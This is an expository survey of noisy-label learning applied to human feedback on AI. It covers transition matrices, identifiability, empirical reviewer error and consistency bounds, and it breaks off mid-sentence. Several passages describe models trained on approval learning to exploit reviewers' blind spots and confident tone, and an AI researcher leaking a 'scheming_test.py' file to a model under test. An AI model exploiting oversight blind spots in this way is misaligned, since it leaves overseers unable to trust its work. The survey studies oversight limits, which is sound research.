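# Learning from labels whose errors grow with task difficulty, as a model of human feedback on capable AI

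## Noisy labels, transition matrices and identifiability

Learning with noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that deals with training data in which some of the labels are wrong. The learner has to find a rule that gives the true labels without knowing which labels in its data are correct. The mathematical study of the problem goes back at least to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, whose 1988 model flips each label with the same fixed probability. Much of the theory since then depends on assumptions about how the errors arise, because those assumptions determine whether a learner can recover the true labels at all.

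Human feedback on AI systems is an example of the same problem. A reviewer approves or rejects each of a language model's answers, and the developers train the model on these verdicts. The reviewer will catch almost every mistake in a short sum, but will often approve a wrong answer that reads well if it is a long proof or a diagnosis outside their field. Specialists miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. The reviewer's errors are therefore concentrated in the hardest answers, which are also the ones for which a capable model is most useful.

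### Clean labels, noisy labels and the matrix between them

Let x be an example, consisting of a question and the model's answer. The *clean label* Y is the true verdict on the answer, right or wrong. The *noisy label* Ỹ is the reviewer's verdict, and the only one the learner sees. Either label can be uncertain given x, so each has a probability distribution. The *clean posterior* P(Y | x) is the probability of each clean label given the example, and the *noisy posterior* P(Ỹ | x) is the probability of each noisy label. With enough reviewed examples, a learner can estimate the noisy posterior to any desired accuracy, but it needs the clean posterior.

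A *Bayes classifier* picks the most probable label for each example, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. The clean posterior and the noisy posterior each define one. A flexible learner that simply fits the reviewer's verdicts approaches the noisy Bayes classifier. Where that classifier disagrees with the clean one, more data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in the wrong label.

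The *transition matrix* T(x) connects the two posteriors. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example x with clean label i receives the noisy label j:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x)

Each row sums to one, and the entries off the diagonal are the flip rates. Adding up all the ways in which a noisy label j can come about gives

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) · P(Y = i | x)

or, in matrix form, noisy posterior = T(x)ᵀ × clean posterior. (Some papers swap the rows and columns, among them *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), and then the transpose sign disappears.)

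With only two labels the formula is short enough to work by hand. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, r the rate of *false rejection* (the reviewer refuses a right answer) and a the rate of *false approval* (the reviewer accepts a wrong one). Then

approval rate = (1 − r) · p + a · (1 − p)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same equation to AI judges to show why the share of answers a judge passes is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, point out that, because of noise, the approval rate goes only from a to 1 − r as p goes from 0 to 1.

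If we know the rate r at which reviewers reject right answers and the rate a at which they approve wrong ones, we can recover the probability p that an answer is right: p = (approval rate − a) / (1 − r − a). This fails when r + a = 1, because reviewers then approve right and wrong answers equally often, so their verdicts carry no information about the truth. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore requires the two flip rates to sum to less than one at every x, not just on average.

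### A ladder of noise models

Noise models differ in how freely T(x) may vary. The most restrictive is *symmetric noise*, in which each of the K possible labels is kept with probability 1 − δ and otherwise replaced by one of the K − 1 wrong labels, chosen uniformly at random. With two labels, this is Angluin and Laird's model, which requires a flip rate below one half.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the flip rates depend only on the clean label, so one matrix T applies to every example. A reviewer who approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, whatever the question, produces this kind of noise. The survey by Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the usual condition for two classes, which is that the two rates must sum to less than one, so one rate can exceed one half. Class-conditional noise is the standard assumption in the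 field, and many methods depend on it.

With *instance-dependent noise*, the flip rates vary from example to example. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that class-conditional noise is described by K² constants, while instance-dependent noise is described by K² functions of an input that may have a million dimensions. Theorists have mostly made progress by restricting those functions. Under Massart noise, every example's flip rate stays below a fixed bound that is itself below one half. Under Tsybakov noise, flip rates can be arbitrarily close to one half, but the share of examples with such rates is limited. The share with a flip rate of at least ½ − t may not exceed A · t^(α/(1−α)), for fixed A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. Under either restriction, the true label is still more likely than not to be the one observed on practically every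 example.

*Difficulty-dependent noise* is instance-dependent noise whose flip rates rise with the difficulty of the example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) creates something close to it by degrading inputs step by step and having a pool of classifiers vote on the label. For example, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until the fur and snout are no longer visible and "cat" becomes a plausible label for the silhouette.

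*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) studies a milder version, in which each example's flip probability is ρ + γ(d − d̄), where ρ is the average rate, d is the example's difficulty, d̄ is the mean difficulty, and γ is a slope small enough to keep every probability below 0.45. The paper tests a learner that chooses which examples to have labelled next. Difficulty-dependent noise reduced this learner's advantage over random choice more than symmetric noise of the same average rate did on one of three small datasets, but not at any tested rate on the other two. The effect is mild, but the 0.45 cap matters here because it excludes examples that most judges get wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can fool most reviewers who cannot check it.

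### Ambiguity, incompetence and novelty

"Difficult" covers at least three different situations, and the conditions behind noisy-label methods fare differently in each.

In cases of *ambiguity*, the true label is itself uncertain. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, cite the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Menon and colleagues count this uncertainty as part of the clean distribution and treat noise as something that labelling adds. If one of two labels is correct with probability p, choosing the less probable label lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which falls to zero as p nears one half. But many methods estimate the transition matrix from *anchor points*, examples that belong to a known class with certainty or nearly so, and an ambiguous example can never be one.

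*Incompetence* is the opposite case, in which the truth is definite but the judge cannot see it. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and repeats the error when asked again. Here |2p − 1| equals one, so every mistake counts in full. Asking more people may not help either. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a review of 132 publications with ten interviews, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that annotators may agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the task and the judge, since a dense technical text that is too hard for a layman may be routine for a specialist.

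Ambiguity and incompetence are easy to confuse because both tend to occur where there are no clear written criteria. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish the two. Whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy question, yet people answer it reliably. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and they argue that human approval on these tasks does not indicate that the work is correct. They expect training to make this worse, because a model that learns from approval keeps the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument about research work by future systems, not a measurement, but the mechanism requires only a reviewer with blind spots and a training process that rewards approval.

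*Novelty* means that the task is unlike those on which anyone has measured the judge's errors, so an old estimate of T no longer applies, whether the judge is good or bad at the new task. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, held AI judges fixed and changed the coding agents whose work they assessed. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. When Li corrected comparisons between agent versions using error rates from the older version, the typical error of the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, though some of that increase may be sampling noise magnified by the correction. Li's judges were language models, so the figures do not carry over to people, but human reviewers face a similar problem with what Bowkis and colleagues call alien mistakes. In their example, an AI doing research names a test file "scheming_test.py",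 which reveals the test to the model being examined. A human colleague would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer may not think to look for it.

### Why one label per example is not enough

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely, however much data there is. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, apply this to a single example. The unknowns are the transition matrix T(x) and the clean posterior, and they are identifiable if no two different pairs of them produce the same distribution of observations. (Liu and colleagues allow one exception, a swap of the names of the classes, which no amount of agreement among labels can detect.)

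With one noisy label per example the definition fails at once. Suppose that an example comes out positive 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues give two explanations:

- The example is certainly positive, and the labeller flips both kinds of label 30% of the time: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- The example is positive with probability 70%, and the labeller flips positives 10% of the time and negatives 23.3% of the time: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 = 0.7.

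Unlimited data would make the 70% estimate more precise but could not show which of the two explanations is right, because there are more unknowns than observable numbers. With two classes, each example has one observable number and three unknowns (p and the two flip rates). With K classes, it has K − 1 observable numbers and K² − 1 unknowns.

In both explanations "positive" is still the best guess, so the difference between them might not matter to somebody who only wants a good classifier. But a third explanation changes the best guess. Suppose the example is positive with probability 40%, and the labeller flips 5% of positives and 53.3% of negatives. The probability of a "positive" label is again 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.533 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the flip rates still sum to less than one. The Bayes classifier for clean labels now picks "negative", while the one for noisy labels picks "positive".

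Here identifiability differs from *consistency*. A method is consistent if it reaches the best possible accuracy on clean labels as the data grow without limit. It can do this without learning T(x) if the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree. Menon and colleagues observe that plain training on noisy labels cannot, in general, be consistent unless they do. If Liu and colleagues' two explanations were the only possible ones, a learner could be consistent without identifying the noise. If the third is also possible, the learner cannot determine the best label either.

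Identifying the transition matrix requires further assumptions or additional kinds of data. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) states that an instance-dependent matrix is not identifiable from noisy examples alone without an added assumption, and restricts itself to the class-conditional case, where all examples share the same few unknowns. Even in that case, *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) finds that the noise rates for two classes are not identifiable unless the data have further structure, such as anchor points. Another option is to collect several independent labels for the same example, and Liu and colleagues prove that three are enough under suitable conditions.

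### Five tiers of difficulty

The following example uses invented rates to illustrate the various methods on the same case. A model's answers are split equally among five tiers of difficulty, A to E, and half the answers in each tier are right. Every answer is definitely right or wrong, so reviewers err because they lack competence, not because the answers are ambiguous. They reject 5% of right answers in every tier, but the share of wrong answers they approve rises steeply with difficulty.

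| Tier | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Share of labels that are wrong | Share of answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| D | 65% | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| E | 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| All | 46% | 5% | 25.5% | 70.5% |

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports errors this lopsided from an AI judge, which passed 39.9% of the customer-service episodes that humans had marked as failing on task correctness but failed only 1.8% of those that humans had marked as passing.

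The overall label error rate of 25.5% conceals two different kinds of failure, though few people who work with noisy data would worry about a rate that size. In tier E, the flip rates sum to exactly one because reviewers approve 95% of answers whether they are right or wrong. Their verdicts therefore carry no information about correctness, even for someone who knows the error rates. In tier D, the flip rates sum to 0.7. Reviewers approve 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so someone who knew those two rates could tell the answers apart given enough verdicts on each. A learner that follows the majority verdict would accept them all, because reviewers approve even wrong answers more than half the time.

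The learner does not have the table, though. Suppose it knows that reviewers approve a certain answer 65% of the time. The answer could be a wrong one from tier D, or a right one that 35% of reviewers reject because it is unfamiliar or badly worded. Both cases have the same noisy posterior but opposite clean labels, so more verdicts of the same kind will not distinguish them unless the learner also knows something about how the reviewers err.

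## How human error grows with task difficulty

Real reviewers' errors may not grow as steeply as those in the five-tier example. To measure how they grow, researchers need reviewers' judgements on tasks of varying difficulty and true answers from a source more reliable than the reviewers. This is easy to arrange for tasks that almost anyone can do, but becomes more difficult as the tasks get harder.

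### Crowdworkers and small photographs

CIFAR-10N is the standard realistic benchmark for noisy labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Three workers labeled each image, and CIFAR-10's official labels serve as the clean labels. A single worker was wrong on about 18% of the images, and the majority vote was wrong on 9%. At least one worker was wrong on 40% of the images, and the "worst" version of the dataset uses a wrong label for each of these.

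These errors look much like independent mistakes. If three people each erred independently on 18% of images, the majority would be wrong on just under 9%, which is close to the rate in the data. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all right on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about one image in 200. CIFAR-10N therefore contains very few images that lead everyone to the same wrong label.

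Workers' errors depend on the image as well as its class. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters with similar visual features and counted how often workers gave each label within each cluster. The error patterns differed visibly between clusters of the same class. Class-conditional noise, which depends only on the class, would produce the same pattern in all five clusters of deer, for example, apart from chance variation. When the researchers generated artificial class-conditional noise with the same average transition matrix, the clusters looked alike. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human errors followed the artificial pattern (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). This is strong evidence of instance-dependent noise, but the test does not show that difficulty explains the differences between clusters.

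A companion dataset, CIFAR-100N, comes closer to measuring difficulty. One worker per image first chose among 20 broad groups and then among 100 specific classes. Workers got the group wrong on 25.6% of the images and the specific class wrong on 40.2%. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label they gave most often was wrong, so they must have mislabelled more than half of the images in each of those classes, even though these questions mostly have a definite answer. This error rate is an average over each class and may not hold for every image in it. Some of the other mistakes in CIFAR-100N come from ambiguous images. Where a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

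### Questions that need a specialist

Errors on CIFAR-10N come mostly from poor images and inattention, since nearly everyone can recognize objects such as trucks. *GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, studies errors by people who lack the knowledge to answer. It contains 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists in the relevant field chose the reference answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

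The non-experts were thus wrong about two times in three on questions with a definite answer. With four options, the right answer can still be the most popular choice even when most people miss it. But a reviewer who approves or rejects a single answer has only two options, so an error rate above one half means the wrong verdict is more common than the right one.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. They then questioned an AI chatbot, GPT-3.5, after being told that it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had picked each participant's questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

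When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in only 72 of 192 cases, an error rate of 62.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the chatbot's right answers. Their false approval rate was close to the 65% of tier D in the five-tier example, but their false rejection rate was much higher than tier D's. The two rates sum to about 0.8, which is below 1, so the verdicts still carried some information. Participants caught fewer errors than the 72 successes suggest, because in 20 of those cases the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

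This is the most direct evidence in these studies that people can accept most of the wrong answers they are shown on questions with definite answers. It covers only one level of difficulty, so it does not show how quickly errors grow as tasks get harder. None of the studies follows the same judges from easy questions to very hard ones, and combining the error rates for photographs and contract law into one curve would be misleading because the tasks are so different.

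### Errors that lean one way

Random mistakes largely cancel when several people vote, as they did on CIFAR-10N. But when each judge is wrong more than half the time, a majority vote is wrong even more often. If three independent judges each had a 62.5% chance of error on every question, their majority would be wrong 68% of the time. It therefore matters what raises people's error rates above one half, and whether the same cause affects all of them.

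One such influence is tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or with no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves as the expert standard. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in fewer outputs than the researchers did. The gap was 5.3 percentage points for cautious text, 16.2 for text with no instruction about tone and 22.3 for assertive text.

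These gaps are differences between overall rates, so they do not give the share of errors that crowdworkers missed. The experts also knew what the study was looking for, and Hosking and colleagues call their own ratings not strictly unbiased. But crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while the experts found fewer in cautious text. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for this reversal, and adding more workers of the same kind would only have confirmed the wrong ranking.

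In the same study, agreement between annotators gives a rough measure of difficulty. Annotators agreed closely on whether a model had refused a request, which is easy to see (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and less on whether a text contained factual errors, which takes work to check (0.64). When other annotators scored overall quality, factual errors also affected those scores much less than refusals did. More assertive text tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although the study could not establish which caused which. Training on such scores would reward a model for sounding confident, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that training on human preferences does make models more assertive. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that learned reward functions also often overvalue length and agreement with the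 user at the expense of factual correctness.

Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, is a second influence. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, talking to the chatbot multiplied the odds participants gave its answer by about 4.5 on average when the answer was right, and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the conversation still made wrong answers more credible. Showing them arguments for both options helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

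Their second study gave people much better conditions. 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions from similar fields. Domain experts had verified the reference answers. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The effect persisted in the second group of participants, who were offered a bonus of $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. This can mislead them because a wrong answer may still contain correct claims, as when a wrong translation from Lojban gets most of its words right.

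Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as the 73% to 74% of those who had the AI's help, but their scores varied far more. Two of the ten beat all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than 98% of them. The assisted participants' scores clustered around the AI's 75%, which suggests that many of them had replaced their own mistakes with the AI's. Ten people are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, showing reviewers an AI's answer turns scattered errors into shared ones, which a vote cannot remove.

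### Preferences and research judgements

Much of the human feedback used to train language models consists of preferences or ratings, for which a true answer is harder to define. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise rates for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

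| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Ambiguity alone would produce a flag rate near 50%, so the rate in SHP does not show that nearly half of its preferences are wrong. When two answers are about equally good, people's choices between them are close to random, and any fixed prediction will conflict with about half of them. Flags can also miss real errors. If annotators consistently prefer confident falsehoods, a model trained on their labels learns to predict that preference, and those labels are not flagged. Pan and colleagues expect more disagreement on complex prompts, but they estimate only one rate per dataset, which does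 not show how noise changes with difficulty.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so agreement is the only available measure of research judgements like these.

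Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, preferences matched in 49% of all judgements, but in 68% of those where a researcher reported strong confidence. The published benchmark keeps only the 92 clearest pairs, on which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement on these at 77%, much higher than on a typical pair. Agreement is 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals.

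Agreement also says less about accuracy than it seems to. If two judges are each right with probability q, independently, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% corresponds to judges who are each right with probability q = 0.87, and agreement of 53% to q = 0.62. The formula gives the same result for q and 1 − q, so 77% agreement fits judges who are right 13% of the time equally well. Nobody would expect experienced researchers to be wrong that often, but the agreement figures alone cannot rule it out. Judges who share a misconception would also agree more often than the formula predicts.

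The recorded discussions partly show why the researchers disagreed. Some disagreements came from ordinary mistakes: in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is ambiguity. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. Such questions have true answers, but nobody knows them yet. Neither *TASTE* nor the flagged preferences show that people are wrong more than half the time on questions with definite answers, even where the rates come close to one half.

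### When the reference answer is wrong

Measuring error on questions with definite answers requires reference answers, and experts make mistakes in those too. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare the strongest AI models. Domain experts checked each question, answer and explanation, and used AI models' attempts as further evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

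Many of the repaired questions had a correct answer and needed only a better explanation, so these counts do not mean that most of the answers were wrong, though some plainly were. One question was about a method in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what happens if the same model does both jobs. The reference answer was that the model accepts less than 100% of its own drafts because of small numerical differences between computations, but in theory it accepts all of them.

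Among the questions that did not pass the first check, the auditors judged the answer wrong in 37% of mathematics questions and 38% of biology and medicine questions. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and could not settle most of the rest. When Zhai and colleagues retested AI models on the items whose question or answer they had corrected, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The gain supports the corrections but is not independent evidence for them, because the auditors had consulted AI models' answers while correcting the items.

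Wrong references distort the error curve in a predictable way. Suppose a judge is wrong on a share e of two-option questions, and the reference answers are wrong on a share k, independently. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured error = e(1 − k) + k(1 − e)

If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a judge with a true error rate of 10% appears to be wrong 26% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to be wrong 74% of the time. Independent reference errors therefore move every measured error rate towards 50%. Shared errors do more harm, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the author of the reference answer counts as correct. Problems that nobody has solved have no reference answer. The curve of error against difficulty is therefore least certain for the hardest problems, where it matters most.

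### Making easy images hard

Islam and colleagues built a benchmark by taking images with known labels and degrading them to make them harder to judge. For CIFAR-10, they apply 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at three strengths each. The noisy label for a damaged image is the prediction of one of four classifiers, chosen at random. The share of wrong labels ranges from 8.3% to 75% across the settings. Under pixelation, it rises from 11.7% at the mildest strength to 58.2% at the strongest.

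The benchmark can thus have a label error rate above 50% while the correct labels stay known. It can also reproduce a gap between judge and learner, because a learner can train on the original clear image with the label that a classifier gave to the damaged version. The errors are also systematic. Under moderate glass blur, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 30 percentage points, and only a fifth of the images with that label show frogs.

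Islam and colleagues measure how far the noise departs from the class-conditional kind by taking the mean squared distance between each image's distribution of labels and the average for its class. This distance is zero if the noise is class-conditional. For many kinds of damage, it rises at first and then levels off or falls as the images become unrecognisable, because the classifiers start to treat them all alike. Something similar could happen with human reviewers on the hardest tasks if they end up approving everything that looks competent, as in tier E.

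The judges in this benchmark are classifiers, however, and a different set of them could favour different wrong classes. When the images are only mildly damaged, the classifiers' labels resemble human ones fairly well. Islam and colleagues compared them with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and found them closer to the human distribution than the labels of an earlier synthetic benchmark. But the CIFAR-10H labellers saw undamaged photographs, so the comparison cannot show how people would label severely damaged ones. The images are also difficult only because they lack visual detail, so the benchmark does not imitate reviewers who can read every word of an answer but lack the knowledge to judge it.

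## When noisy labels still point to the right answer

Reviewers can be wrong quite often without misleading a learner. If 30% of reviewers reject a correct proof and the rest approve it, a learner that follows the majority still accepts it. The learner is misled when most reviewers judge an answer wrongly. Several theorems make this precise, and they imply that the overall share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of how much those labels harm learning.

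### Flips that ignore the label

Menon and colleagues begin with noise whose flip rate ρ(x) varies from example to example but is the same for both labels. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of easy answers and 40% of hard ones, whether those answers are right or wrong, would produce noise of this kind. With both flip rates equal to ρ, the formula for the approval rate becomes

approval rate = (1 − ρ) · p + ρ · (1 − p)

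where p is again the probability that the answer is right. Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

approval rate − ½ = (1 − 2ρ) · (p − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the approval rate is above one half exactly when p is. The noise moves approval rates closer to one half but never past it. The clean and noisy Bayes classifiers therefore agree on every example, however much ρ(x) varies within that limit.

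A learner with limited data only comes close to the noisy Bayes classifier, so it also matters how far small mistakes on the noisy labels translate into mistakes on the clean ones. The *regret* of a rule is its error rate minus that of the best possible rule. Picking the less probable label for an example adds |2p − 1| to the expected error on clean labels. On noisy labels it adds only (1 − 2ρ) · |2p − 1|, by the equation above. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ converts the noisy cost into the clean one, and using the largest flip rate for every example gives the theorem:

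clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2ρₘₐₓ)

If the largest flip rate is 45% and a rule's noisy regret is 1%, its clean regret is at most 10%. With enough data and a flexible enough model, plain training on the noisy labels drives the noisy regret to zero. The clean regret then goes to zero too, so plain training is consistent.

This bound becomes useless as the largest flip rate approaches one half, even if only a handful of examples are that noisy. Menon and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that also depends on the average of 1 / (1 − 2ρ(x)), so that a few very noisy examples do limited harm. They illustrate it with 16 artificial examples. One has a flip rate of 49%, and the others share a lower rate, which they vary between 10% and 40%. The regret tends to zero in every case, and is much smaller when the other 15 are less noisy. But p is exactly one half for the example with 49%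 noise, so either guess is equally good, and the simulation does not test a very noisy example with a definite answer.

The guarantee also covers only the error rate. A developer who wants to accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs a cut-off on the approval rate of 0.9 − 0.8ρ, which is 82% for answers with a flip rate of 10% and 58% for those with a flip rate of 40%. The cut-off is the same for every flip rate only at p = ½, so a developer who wants any other standard has to know ρ(x).

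People mislabel right and wrong answers at different rates, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did, but this imbalance does not matter by itself when questions have definite answers. Each example then has only one possible clean label, so only one of its two flip rates applies, and ρ(x) can stand for that rate. The theorem then requires only that every such rate stay below one half. Those participants' false approval rate of 62.5% breaks this condition. A result by Diochnos also suggests that the pattern of errors matters less than their rate. When some rule fits the clean labels perfectly, plain training is statistically no harder under malicious label noise, in which an adversary chooses the errors, than under random flips.

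If the answers are ambiguous, unequal error rates can mislead a learner even when both are well below one half. For example, if an answer is 55% likely to be right, and reviewers reject 30% of right answers and approve 10% of wrong ones, the approval rate is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 43%. Most reviewers therefore reject an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

### Noise that peaks at the boundary

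Developers often want to rank answers as well as accept or reject them, for example to pick the best of several attempts. A common measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Noisy labels can reverse the ranking of two answers even when both flip rates are below one half. Menon and colleagues give an example in which an answer with probability p of being right has a flip rate of p/2, so answers more likely to be right get noisier labels. An answer that is 95% likely to be right then has an approval rate of 52%, while one that is 75% likely to be right has an approval rate of 56%. The majority verdict is correct for both, but the answer less likely to be right ranks higher.

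*Boundary-consistent noise* rules such cases out. Each example has a score, the flip rates depend only on that score, and they sum to less than one everywhere. Three further conditions apply:

- An example with a higher p always has a higher score.
- Neither flip rate falls as the score rises towards the boundary, where p crosses one half, and neither rises beyond it.
- The false rejection rate minus the false approval rate never increases as the score rises.

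The ranking survives the noise, and the reason is easiest to see when the two flip rates are equal. The approval rate then differs from one half by (1 − 2ρ) · (p − ½). As p moves away from the boundary at one half in either direction, the second factor grows in size and the noise falls, so the approval rate moves further from one half in the same direction. Approval therefore rises with p throughout.

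The third condition holds when the flip rates are equal or constant, but some plausible human errors violate it. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of wrong answers when p is at most one half and make no other mistakes. An answer with p = 0.4 then has an approval rate of 64%, while an answer with p = 0.6 has a rate of 60%. The worse answer gets the higher approval rate because false approvals are concentrated on answers that are probably wrong.

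Under boundary-consistent noise, Menon and colleagues prove a bound on ranking that resembles their bound on classification. Let π be the share of answers that are right, π̃ the share that reviewers approve, and m the largest sum of the two flip rates. Then

clean ranking regret ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / π(1 − π)] · noisy ranking regret / (1 − m)

They also show that an existing algorithm, the Isotron of Kalai and Sastry, can learn efficiently from such labels. It applies when the score is a weighted sum of the example's features, w · x, and p is u(w · x) for some unknown curve u that never falls. If the noise depends on the same score, the approval rate is also a never-falling curve of w · x. Noise changes the curve but leaves the weights w alone. Logistic regression fixes the shape of the curve in advance and can go wrong when noise bends it, whereas the Isotron learns the curve from the data:

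1. Start with all weights at zero and a simple ramp for u.
2. Subtract the current prediction u(w · x) from each label (0 or 1), multiply the difference by the features x, and add the average of these products to w.
3. Sort the examples by their new scores and replace u with the never-falling curve that fits the labels best in the least-squares sense.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The algorithm needs no estimate of the flip rates. Menon and colleagues prove that a variant that limits the steepness of u finds the best ranking as the amount of data grows and, if the flip rates are equal, the best classifier too.

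The researchers tested the Isotron on handwritten digits, with artificial label noise meant to imitate an annotator who confuses similar digits. At the second-highest noise level, it distinguished 0 from 9 with 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for ridge regression and 80% for logistic regression. At the highest noise level, all three scored between 70% and 72% on that task. The Isotron still distinguished 6 from 7 with 99% accuracy at the highest noise level, while the other two reached 94%. Because the researchers designed the noise to fit their model, these results give little evidence about how real annotators' errors behave.

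Under boundary-consistent noise, difficulty is mainly ambiguity. The hardest examples have p near one half, where a wrong guess adds least to the expected error. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences, is similar in that people's choices are most random when two answers are about equally good. Menon and colleagues also allow definite labels, with difficulty meaning closeness to the line that separates the two classes. But nothing in their model suggests that a polished proof that is certainly wrong, but that most reviewers accept, would fall near that line.

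### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, drop the assumption that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree and measure how far they do. Their *relative signal strength* compares the lead of the top label in the noisy posterior with the corresponding lead in the clean posterior:

M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ P(Ỹ = i | x) − P(Ỹ = j | x)] / [maxᵢ P(Y = i | x) − P(Y = j | x)]

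where 0/0 counts as infinity. Suppose an example with three possible labels certainly belongs to class 2, so its clean posterior is (0, 1, 0), and its noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Class 2 leads class 1 by 0.3 in the noisy posterior and by 1 in the clean one, a ratio of 0.3. Its lead over class 3 gives a ratio of 0.5. The signal strength is the smaller of these, 0.3. If the noisy posterior were (0, 0, 1), the noisy top label would be class 3. Setting j = 3 then makes the numerator zero, so the signal strength is zero, as it is whenever the noisy posterior favours the wrong label.

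With two labels, the measure is

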